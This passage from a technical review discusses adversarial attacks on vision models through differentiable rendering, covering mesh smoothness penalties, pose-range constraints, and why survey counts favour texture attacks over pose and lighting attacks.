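where Δvᵢ is the movement of vertex i and the sum runs over each vertex i and its neighbours q. Moving one vertex by 1 while its six neighbours stay still gives a penalty of 12, because the sum counts each pair twice. Moving the entire mesh by 1 gives a penalty of 0. The term therefore discourages jagged surfaces, which can change the shading most strongly, but leaves the object free to slide. Finding the right weight for it also adds computation, since each attack runs five rounds of 1,000 gradient steps with different weights.

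Attacks usually restrict camera and pose to a range. Dong and colleagues use a tanh function to keep every sampled viewpoint within set limits. The tanh could stall a gradient search near those limits, as it did for GDPA's location branch. The width of the range also determines how much a search can improve on guessing. Guessing is enough if almost every pose in the range causes an error, as in Alcorn and colleagues' test. An efficient search is more valuable in the narrower range that Madan and colleagues use.

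### Why texture attacks are more common

Hull and colleagues reviewed 28 works, 24 of which describe attacks. They count 15 that change textures, 7 that change geometry, 5 that change pose, 2 that change illumination and 1 that changes the sensor. Some works belong to more than one group. They explain that textures are the most common target because the first adversarial examples were 2D images, and a texture is the closest equivalent on a 3D object.

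Easier gradients probably also contributed. The survey describes three pose attacks in some detail (Alcorn et al., Zeng et al. and Dong et al.), and all three got their main results from loss values alone. Alcorn et al. also tried renderer gradients, with little success.

Lighting does not fit this explanation. Only two works attack it, even though its gradients can be exact, as in Liu and colleagues' renderer. Hull and colleagues attribute this to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene. Another likely reason is that lighting has few parameters, which made it a weak attack in Zeng and colleagues' tests even with gradients. Textures and meshes have both reliable gradients and thousands of adjustable values, so we cannot tell from the counts how much each advantage contributes to their popularity.

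The survey covers attacks based on differentiable rendering, so its scope also favours parameters that can be optimised with gradients. It omits CMA-Search and ASD, which both search over camera and lighting. The true imbalance between texture and pose is therefore probably smaller than 15 to 5.
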